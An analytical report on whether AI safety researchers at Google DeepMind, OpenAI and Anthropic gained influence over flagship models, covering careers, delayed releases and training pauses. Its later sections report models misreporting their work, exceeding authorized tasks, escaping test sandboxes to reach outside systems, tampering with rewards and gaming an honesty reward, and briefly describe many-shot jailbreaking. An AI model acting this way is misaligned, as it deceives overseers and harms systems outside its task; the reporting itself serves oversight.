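Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that usually comes with a new model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a first model card about three weeks after the launch.

Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, it said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Developers and the public were already using the model by May. This practice lets a company postpone its report for as long as it calls a model a preview.

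In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul and calling the release a dangerous precedent. Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was meeting its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had been through rigorous safety checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

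Google's reply addressed whether anyone had tested the model, while much of the complaint was about when the public could see the results. The episode weakens Shah's claim that Google can be trusted because it promises so little, since Google had made these promises and many people who read them thought it had broken them.

Version 3.1 of the framework counts any release to people outside Google as an external deployment, so Google can't avoid the assessment by calling a model experimental. But the section on disclosure is mainly about telling governments when a model poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with, and it sets no deadline for publishing a report.

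### Releases that Google held back

Argon is the clearest example of Google restricting a Gemini model because of what it could do. At first, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google wanted to avoid misuse by hackers, and that Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The experts were to receive a version without the usual restrictions on cyber requests so that they could find and fix software flaws. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* lists four protections that Google wanted to strengthen before a wider release: safeguards against misuse, defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which the model runs.

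It is harder to say who influenced this restriction. ASAT and its partner teams help assess cyber capabilities, and their results may have led to it. But Anthropic had already limited access to a similar model, and in June the American government had forced it to temporarily suspend two others. Google was taking part in a voluntary government process for early access, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* suggests that Google wanted to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's. A company with no safety team might have done the same. Google also said it wanted to make Argon available to developers, businesses and consumers as soon as possible, so the restriction was meant to be short.

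At the first Gemini launch in December 2023, Google held back Ultra, the largest version, to complete safety checks that included testing by outsiders. It released Ultra in February 2024. The checks were planned, so the delay shows that safety work could take up time in the schedule, but not that anyone found a problem. Later that month, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, a feature it had already released, because users publicly complained about historically inaccurate images.

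Gemini 3.5 Pro was long delayed for a different reason. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to improve the model's abilities, especially in coding, and that new training data had helped less than the company hoped. Google was evidently willing to miss a date announced by its chief executive if a model wasn't good enough. It has not publicly cancelled a Gemini release over a safety finding, whereas OpenAI did so with one of its models in September 2026. Google may have fixed problems before announcing a date, which outsiders would not normally hear about.

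### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index comparing the main developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+ (2.67), OpenAI a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind a C (2.08), on a scale where an A is worth 4. Eight experts graded the companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

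Because of this method, the index partly measures how much a company discloses. A developer that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly, and Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would count against it even if the testing was excellent. The grades also depend on the panel's judgement, and a difference of 0.23 between OpenAI and Google is too small to mean much. The institute wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, which may affect what it chooses to measure. The December 2025 grades predate version 3.1 of the framework and the Argon report.

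Shah distrusts most scorecards because he thinks AI safety requires more attention to detail than most of them give it. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, whose founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, reads the companies' policies and model cards line by line. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he believes at least some of its conclusions, and hopes companies might one day compete for a higher score. Stein-Perlman was running it alone at the time, and Shah thought he might be working on it only half-time.

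## Where DeepMind's safety researchers went

Google does not publish a list of its safety staff, but DeepMind's safety researchers have put their names on papers and posts since the team's early days. The later careers of sixteen of these researchers, a small sample, give some idea of how common it was to move elsewhere.

Eight of the sixteen wrote the 2017 paper *AI Safety Gridworlds*: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. The other eight signed posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection that Krakovna put together under her online name, Vika (2022). They are Rohin Shah, Geoffrey Irving, Zachary Kenton, David Lindner, Vikrant Varma, Mary Phuong, Ramana Kumar and Elliot Catt.

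The cohort is incomplete. The nine people who signed the 2022 posts (the eight and Krakovna) were less than half of the two alignment subteams, which had about 20 to 25 full-time staff that year by one team member's count. The cohort may also understate drift out of the field, if researchers who publish on long-term risk are more likely to stay than colleagues who don't.

The table sorts the sixteen by the latest role on public record.

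| Latest documented role | Number | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety at Google DeepMind | 7 | Everitt, Kenton, Krakovna, Lindner, Phuong, Shah, Varma |
| Safety elsewhere | 2 | Irving, Leike |
| Capability work | 0 | |
| Capability leadership | 0 | |
| Other | 1 | Legg |
| Worked on Gemini, task unknown | 1 | Catt |
| Later role not traced | 5 | Kumar, Lefrancq, Martic, Orseau, Ortega |

For most of the seven in the first row, the evidence is that they signed a Google DeepMind safety paper in 2025. Six of them co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long statement of the company's plans, and Phuong was first author of another safety paper that year. Signing a paper in 2025 doesn't prove that someone still had the same job in late 2026. Lindner also describes himself as an alignment researcher at the company, and Shah was still writing on behalf of ASAT in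 July 2026.

Legg counts as "other" because he co-founded DeepMind and has always had wider duties than safety research. The last row contains five people whose careers were not traced beyond the paper or post that named them. Information about their careers may still be public.

Nine of the sixteen did safety research and have a known later role, and none of the nine took up capability leadership. Nine people are too few to establish much. Suppose that one safety researcher in five really did end up in capability leadership, and that their careers were independent of one another. The chance of finding no such person in a group of nine would still be

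0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. The cohort is good evidence against drift having been the usual career at DeepMind, but not against its having happened now and then.

The six unclear cases probably don't include anyone who ran Gemini's training, because someone in that job would be easy to notice. They could easily include someone doing ordinary capability work, so the zero for capability work is much less certain than the zero for running Gemini's training.

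### Those who stayed

Krakovna has one of the longest records in the cohort. She co-wrote the gridworlds paper in 2017, announced the team's blog in 2018, published on threat models in 2022 and co-authored two of the company's main safety papers in 2025. She also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit whose index gave Google DeepMind a C.

Shah and Irving were recruiting for the alignment teams in 2022. Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He therefore led the team while its agenda moved towards Gemini, but did not move into a capability job.

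Phuong's work is an example of how a safety researcher can contribute to a flagship model through testing. She co-wrote a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which the developers of the first Gemini cited when describing their own tests for dangerous capabilities. In one test, they checked whether the model would identify opportunities to tamper with the computer systems around it and act on them. Without hints, it generally failed to identify them.

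In 2025 Phuong was first author of a paper on stealth and situational awareness, with Lindner, Krakovna and Shah among her co-authors. According to Shah and Farquhar, ASAT now uses the tests from that paper when it assesses Google's models. The results feed into decisions under the Frontier Safety Framework, so her work has some influence on safety, but this doesn't give her authority over how Gemini is trained.

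### Leike and Irving

Leike, first author on the gridworlds paper, left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and led alignment research there. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month, again to lead a safety team. He has worked at three of the companies that build the most advanced models, and his job titles at all three were in safety.

Before joining DeepMind, Irving worked on safety at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the original proposal for training AI systems through debate. In February 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced that he would join as a research lead. UKTN's *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team* reports that he was a director at DeepMind for three years.

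Irving probably had more experience building large language models than anyone else in the cohort. He was the last author on the Gopher paper, helped supervise Sparrow and contributed to the first Gemini. A capability team would have had good reason to want him, but his next documented job was at a public body that studies and tests other people's models.

UKTN also cited an April 2024 Politico report that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory to have let the institute test its models before release. Nothing connects this to Irving's arrival two months earlier, and Google had agreed in principle to such tests in 2023.

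### Who led the first Gemini

*Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first generation of models, is the best public evidence on whether anyone from the safety teams took a leading Gemini post. It lists more than a thousand people and defines their roles. Leads were responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, core contributors had significant impact throughout, and contributors were involved only part of the time.

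Five people were responsible for Gemini as a whole. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were programme leads, which the paper defines as an organisational role. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals set the project's technical direction, and Slav Petrov set the direction of post-training. The jobs of these last three fit the definition of capability leadership almost word for word. None of the sixteen people in the cohort held any of these posts or led a sub-team.

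Even the safety roles went to other people. Jilin Chen led safety for the model, and Harish Ganapathy co-led Gemini Safety. Neither had co-written the gridworlds paper, the 2022 posts or the Sparrow paper. David Silver, best known for his work on AlphaGo, co-led fine-tuning.

Only four of the cohort appear in the contributor list, Phuong and Catt as core contributors and Krakovna and Irving as contributors. The list doesn't give their tasks. Phuong probably worked on the dangerous-capability tests, given her earlier paper, but there is no similar evidence of what Catt worked on.

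The Sparrow paper had much more overlap with Gemini. Excluding Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, who were research advisers on Sparrow, it had 32 authors. At least 18 of them also worked on the first Gemini, at least seven as core contributors. The comparison is imperfect because many of the 32 were ethics researchers or engineers rather than members of a safety team, and Leike had left DeepMind long before Gemini. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the Scalable Alignment Team's closer ties to model building in 2022.

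Gemini's testers also reused some of Sparrow's methods. They measured stereotyping in text with the same set-up as Glaese and colleagues. On the test where Sparrow had become more biased during reinforcement learning, Gemini's average score stayed close to zero, which means little bias in either direction. The testers added that models now answered nearly 99% of questions correctly on most tests of this kind, so a good score was no longer very informative.

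Later contributor lists are less useful for identifying Gemini's leaders. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) lists Kavukcuoglu and Sergey Brin among the other names, without titles. Anyone looking for the leaders after 2023 has to rely on announcements, interviews and job titles.

### Sparrow's authors

Amelia Glaese, one of Sparrow's technical leads, did get a leading post on Gemini. She is in the 2023 list as "Lead, Human Data". Human data includes the ratings and example responses that developers use to train a model, and Sparrow had also depended on it.

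Whether this counts as drift depends on how much of post-training Glaese controlled. Human data affects nearly everything a chatbot does, including how well it writes code, so her job was not limited to safety. But she was responsible for one sub-team, while Petrov had authority over all of post-training. Under the definition, she held an important position in capability work but did not have capability leadership. Whether DeepMind hired her for safety research is also unclear, because the Sparrow paper doesn't list each author's team. Of the safety-related careers visible in the 2023 list, hers comes closest to drift.

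Ramona Comanescu, an author of the Sparrow paper and a core contributor to the first Gemini, is now a staff research engineer in London. She works on Gemini's post-training, as many capability researchers do, but her focus is safety and alignment.

At least three of Sparrow's four joint first authors went to OpenAI. In 2024 Nat McAleese was first author of an OpenAI paper on a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Maja Trebacz and Leike were co-authors, so two generations of DeepMind safety researchers were working together at a rival. OpenAI presented the project as a way to help people supervise AI systems whose mistakes are hard to spot.

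Glaese joined OpenAI too, and was the last author of its December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a method in which developers teach a model the text of their safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Sparrow's 23 rules had served a similar purpose, but Sparrow was not required to reason about them in writing.

Both papers count as safety research, but they show only what the three were publishing in 2024, and OpenAI may have given them other work before or since. Google still lost people with a rare combination of experience, because in 2022 few researchers had trained a large chatbot with reinforcement learning, and fewer had done it to study safety.

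### Anca Dragan

Dragan is the hardest person to classify. She isn't in the cohort, because she had no part in DeepMind's safety work before 2023. When she became head of AI Safety and Alignment in 2024, she had authority over only Gemini Safety's part of post-training, so the role doesn't count as capability leadership.

The work of that part of post-training has since become more ambitious, at least as Google described it in a June 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). The person hired would rethink how developers train safety into models, especially for long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and would "design and ship post-training recipes". Google preferred candidates who had spent three years getting reinforcement-learning methods or their equivalent into finished models, and offered a base salary of $262,000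 to $365,000 in Mountain View.

Dragan's remit appears to have grown beyond safety training. In *What to optimize for*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, she described her career as an effort to work out what AI systems should aim for, which she considers a deeper question than how to make them achieve it. She said she was helping to make Gemini "a useful and safe collaborator for humanity", which is a wider goal than safety alone, though the abstract of her talk doesn't give her a job title in post-training.

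The clearest evidence came five months later, when Shah, who reported to her, told 80,000 Hours that she was co-leading Gemini's post-training. He did not describe her as leading only the safety part, and he had no obvious reason to get her job wrong.

If his description was accurate, Dragan meets both conditions for drift. Google brought her in to lead safety research, and by December 2025 she shared authority over the post-training of its flagship model. The main doubt is how she and her co-lead divided the work. If her co-lead handled everything except safety and alignment, her authority would have been much the same as in 2024. Her usual public title, Director of AI Safety and Alignment, fits either arrangement. Her case is probably drift, and it is the only one at Google DeepMind supported by good evidence.

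Dragan kept responsibility for the safety organisation when she took on post-training, so the safety teams did not lose their leader. Her promotion came after the merger and after Google had put ASAT and Gemini Safety under one head, so it is weak evidence of what happened to safety researchers while DeepMind kept them separate from model building.

### A resignation over military contracts

Some safety researchers leave without joining a capability team or another safety team. Alex Turner, who co-wrote several of Google DeepMind's safety papers in 2025, resigned in 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon and published a long essay explaining why.

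Turner began his campaign in January, after federal officers killed at least two people during immigration operations in the United States. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner began trying to stop Google from accepting a deal without such limits.

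Turner wrote a petition to Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google Research within a day or two. He also recruited colleagues to sign a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it, and Turner takes credit for eight of those signatures. Dean signed the brief.

Turner's main proposal was a 25-page framework for military contracts. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of Google's AI to profile people from bulk data unless they were already under investigation. The company's chief scientist would have appointed a body of seven senior staff to review contracts. Google's management could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff.

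On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they passed him on to their subordinates and he never received an evaluation. Later that month the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considered this wording unenforceable. The contract also gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

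Most of Turner's objections concerned what people might do with Gemini, but he also raised a problem in ASAT's own field. Google expects to catch a misaligned model partly by reading its chain of thought. Turner assumes, though he admits he is guessing about the technical arrangement, that a classified version of Gemini would run in a sealed military data centre, where Google's staff could not see this reasoning and nobody else would have the training to check it. If he is right, Google would lose one of its main safeguards in a place where a misaligned model could do great damage.

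The essay is strong evidence of why Turner left but weaker evidence of how others acted. He deliberately gives few details of private conversations and tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of them. The two policy staff might explain the missing evaluation differently.

Turner had not lined up another job. He writes that he did not approach rival laboratories, declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed at the time of writing. He then knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of security for Android. Even after Kirsch and Liguori resigned in October, few people were known to have left over the issue, and only some of them worked on safety.

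The episode is also relevant to safety researchers' influence, because limits on military use are restrictions on a model. A safety researcher got a detailed proposal to Google DeepMind's chief executive within three months of starting his campaign, but it apparently had no effect on the contract. Google's internal checks did sometimes have an effect. Turner himself cites a Bloomberg report that the company withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it told the government it lacked the resources.

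## Safety researchers and model development at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anca Dragan's promotion at Google had a precedent at OpenAI. Dario Amodei went from leading OpenAI's safety research to helping set its whole research direction, and the company's alignment team later developed the training method behind ChatGPT. Amodei left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which both builds frontier models and studies their dangers.

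### Amodei and GPT-3

After moving from Google Brain, Amodei was OpenAI's team lead for AI safety until 2018, research director until 2019 and vice-president of research until 2020, according to the profile sites me.sh (*Dario Amodei*) and Lessie AI. Neither site is especially reliable, but OpenAI (2020) confirmed his leading role in research when it announced his departure. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder.

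GPT-3 was a flagship model because it was OpenAI's most powerful language model and the company launched its first commercial product, a service for outside programmers, soon after introducing it. Amodei's job therefore fits the definition of capability leadership. He is the clearest case of drift at any of the three companies.

Dario Amodei continued his safety research after he was promoted to vice-president at OpenAI. In that role he also led several teams working on long-term safety, including interpretability and human preferences, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. He led them until he left the company.

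Some of the research that led to GPT-3 is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. Nicholas Joseph, who now leads pre-training at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that several of Anthropic's founders had done much of the early work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power. This gave OpenAI the confidence to train a model that was expensive for its time. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues found that a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to

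C^−0.05

where *C* is the computing power used in training, provided that the model and its data grow in step. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Safety researchers can use such a forecast to estimate when models might become dangerous, and executives can use it to decide whether a bigger model is worth paying for.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

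OpenAI's safety researchers soon applied the 2017 human-preferences method to text. In 2020 they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to those of a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

The next step was to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Long Ouyang and colleagues presented the result, InstructGPT, in the 2022 paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike.

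About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request. Ranking *K* answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36, whereas choosing between two clips, as people did in 2017, gives only one. The researchers used these comparisons for reinforcement learning, which made the model worse at some standard tests. They called this side effect an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some pre-training data back in.

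People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the researchers' tests. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's pre-training.

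ChatGPT followed in November 2022, trained in nearly the same way but with conversations added to the data. Safety researchers had changed how OpenAI trained its flagship model, and Rohin Shah's team at Google still finds it difficult to do the same there. They had also turned a system that continued text into a product anyone could use. This helped start the race that led Google to merge its two laboratories.

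Other companies would probably have built something similar before long. Google already had LaMDA, and DeepMind had Sparrow. OpenAI's alignment team may have brought popular chatbots forward by a year or so, but their arrival probably did not depend on its work. Working on the method also did not necessarily lead to a job in capabilities, since Leike stayed in safety.

### The Superalignment team

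In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Leike and Sutskever led it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever had been setting the direction of OpenAI's research, so his move into safety was the reverse of Amodei's.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This is less generous than it sounds because it excludes any compute OpenAI acquired later. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If OpenAI was using 200 units a year by the fourth year, the team's share that year would be 2.5%.

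Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power. Both leaders announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving some of its members to other groups. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes posts in which Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for [computing resources]" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

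Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint fits their account. Together they are good evidence that the team had little power over resources, even with a co-founder in charge and a published number to cite. The reason is less clear. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The team may have lost support both because of that dispute and because other projects mattered more to the company.

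### Safety leadership at OpenAI after 2024

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, set up OpenAI's preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks. In July 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had moved him to a different research job. CNBC's sources said the new job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC he would still do core safety work, and its statement in Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) described the move as a bigger role in the research organisation.

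Reasoning was important to OpenAI's commercial plans. Later that year, the company released its first reasoning model, which used a chain of thought and was better at mathematics and coding than earlier models. Madry had therefore probably moved, at least in part, from safety to capability work. There is no public evidence that he had authority over the training of a flagship model, so his reassignment does not meet the definition of drift used here.

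Altman said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over preparedness as part of "unifying our safety work", according to Verdict. By the following spring, Candela had left the team too. OpenAI's spokesperson said several teams now shared the work, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also spread from one team to many, but the head of the original team stayed.

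In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one manager. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

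Amelia Glaese, now at OpenAI, co-led Sparrow at DeepMind and then worked on the first Gemini. Her current job gives her authority over safety and at least some other research. If that includes directing post-training, her career may count as drift, but it is still unclear whether DeepMind hired her for safety research.

### One organisation for both at Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. In its farewell message, OpenAI said it understood that their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It develops the Claude models, which compete with Gemini and ChatGPT.

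Anthropic builds frontier models partly so that its safety researchers can study them. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he does not see safety and capabilities as separate tracks, because safety research often depends on what the newest models can do. He gave the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an AI giving harmful answers until the model continues the pattern. Anthropic's safety researchers could study this only because they had models that accepted very long prompts. Joseph also thinks people who care about safety accomplish much more working together than spread across companies.

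In the same interview, Wiblin raised two objections. One came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes taking capability jobs at leading laboratories because they leave less time to solve safety problems. The other was that Claude 4 didn't need to be trained, because the models of 2024 already allowed more valuable safety research than anyone had managed to do. The second objection is difficult to answer with the jailbreaking example, because that research needed long prompts but didn't need Anthropic to keep pace with OpenAI. The stronger argument for keeping pace is that a company with a leading model can show its rivals that safety measures are affordable, though this works only if the rivals adopt them too.

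Under this arrangement, safety researchers have sometimes worked temporarily on capabilities. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Joseph's team lacked the staff for a critical research project. During a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and most of Perez's team worked on the project for the next two weeks. Joseph found this reassuring because it meant the safety researchers also believed Anthropic had to stay at the frontier. However, that belief also gives them less reason to resist future requests for help with capability work.

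In 2026 some staff moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how pre-training and reinforcement learning researchers, along with about 150 product engineers, temporarily moved to safeguards and security work. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had returned by early summer. Both transfers were easier because the two groups worked for the same organisation.

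### Who became a capability leader

There is little evidence that Joseph was a safety researcher before he ran pre-training, though he is often cited as an example of that move. He was in charge of pre-training by May 2024, with a team of more than 40 people. He still held the post two years later, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined his team (Quartz, 2026; Fortune, 2026). But he says that at OpenAI he worked on models that write code, after several years in robotics. Unless OpenAI hired him for a safety team, he moved from one capability job to another.

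Tom Brown is also an ambiguous case. He co-wrote the 2017 human-preferences paper, was first author of the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and then co-founded Anthropic, where he has run the computing infrastructure. He clearly moved from a safety project to a leading role in building models, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had hired him to do safety research, and running infrastructure is not quite the same as having authority over training.

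The table uses the categories from the DeepMind cohort.

| Person | Safety work | Later role | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Led AI safety at OpenAI | Co-led OpenAI's research, then chief executive of Anthropic | Capability leadership (drift) |
| Nicholas Joseph | None established | Head of pre-training at Anthropic | Capability leadership (drift not established) |
| Tom Brown | Co-wrote the 2017 human-preferences paper | GPT-3, then infrastructure at Anthropic | Capability work |
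| Mia Glaese | Co-led Sparrow at DeepMind | Vice-president of research and safety at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Aleksander Madry | Led preparedness at OpenAI | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI | Probably capability work |
| Jan Leike | Led alignment at OpenAI | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | Safety elsewhere |
| Johannes Heidecke | Led safety systems at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Later role not traced |

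The seven people in the table are there because they got important jobs or left prominent ones, so the proportion who became capability leaders doesn't show how common this is among safety researchers at either company. Still, a single such career can matter more than dozens of ordinary ones. One of the two people who set OpenAI's research direction in 2020 had started there in safety, and he now runs a company that trains frontier models.

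### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking first.

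Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The developers had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a trade-off, because a more persistent model is also more likely to push past deliberate limits.

This is the best public evidence that safety tests at any of the three companies can stop the release of a flagship model. OpenAI changed course even though it had planned to launch the model within weeks.

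The decision doesn't show that Jain's team could have stopped the release alone. OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or whether anyone opposed it. Executives also had commercial reasons to agree with the safety staff, since business customers would dislike an agent that misreports its work. Stopping the release cost OpenAI less because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company plans to keep refining the underlying model, which may shape later versions of GPT-6.

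OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and attack secure systems without a person's help. OpenAI treated this dangerous ability as manageable with safeguards. A tendency to exceed instructions is harder to contain with safeguards, because a permitted task from the user can lead to the harm.

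### Pauses in training

Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models attacked real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that many jobs involving Astra models stayed on hold after the two weeks, until the company could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. This gave safety researchers, at least for a time, the priority on its computers that Leike's team had struggled to get.

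Another incident followed on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Staff may have needed the time to understand the alert or to get permission to act. Only a wait for permission would be evidence of weak authority, and OpenAI's published timeline does not show which explanation is correct.

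After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported this as the second such pause by a leading laboratory. An environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the result, and the risky ones can teach a model to hack or give it a chance to do so. Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts and then resumed most of the training. Some environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

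The pause affected only part of Anthropic's training, and the company has not disclosed how much. The pause followed public embarrassment and a similar step by OpenAI, so an executive with little interest in long-term safety might have made the same decision. Two earlier interventions are more informative because no public incident forced them.

In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and was adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The developers returned to a version from before the problem and changed the training environments. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought,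 which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

Safety concerns therefore changed how Anthropic trained a flagship model while training was still under way. But a model that cheats on its training tasks is also a worse product, so developers who cared only about capability would want to fix some of the same faults. Anthropic admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It has not said whether those reviewers were safety staff, or whether anyone had pressed them to keep training on schedule.

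Anthropic also ran an experiment to see what happens without these checks. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment supports the safety researchers' case for checking environments, but it does not measure how much harm the checks prevented, because a normal training run would contain a much smaller proportion of bad environments.

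### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained a stronger commitment than any of these pauses. The company listed dangerous capabilities in advance and promised not to train models that had them until suitable safeguards were in place. Joseph liked the effect on incentives. Safety teams had to make a model safe enough before Anthropic could sell it, which put them "under the same pressure as our product teams".

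Wiblin raised the objection that companies might abandon such policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception is very wide, since several companies are usually close to the frontier.

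Safety staff at Anthropic lost a rule they could have cited against their own management. It isn't public how many objected or whether some helped write the new policy. The August pause shows that Anthropic can stop some training without a formal pledge. But the pause lasted weeks and didn't affect most of the company's work, whereas the old pledge could have halted development of a whole model until the safeguards were in place. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic would now do that voluntarily. In its August post, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage.

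### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three days after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff had examined their phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages. The company told the newspaper it had dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out".

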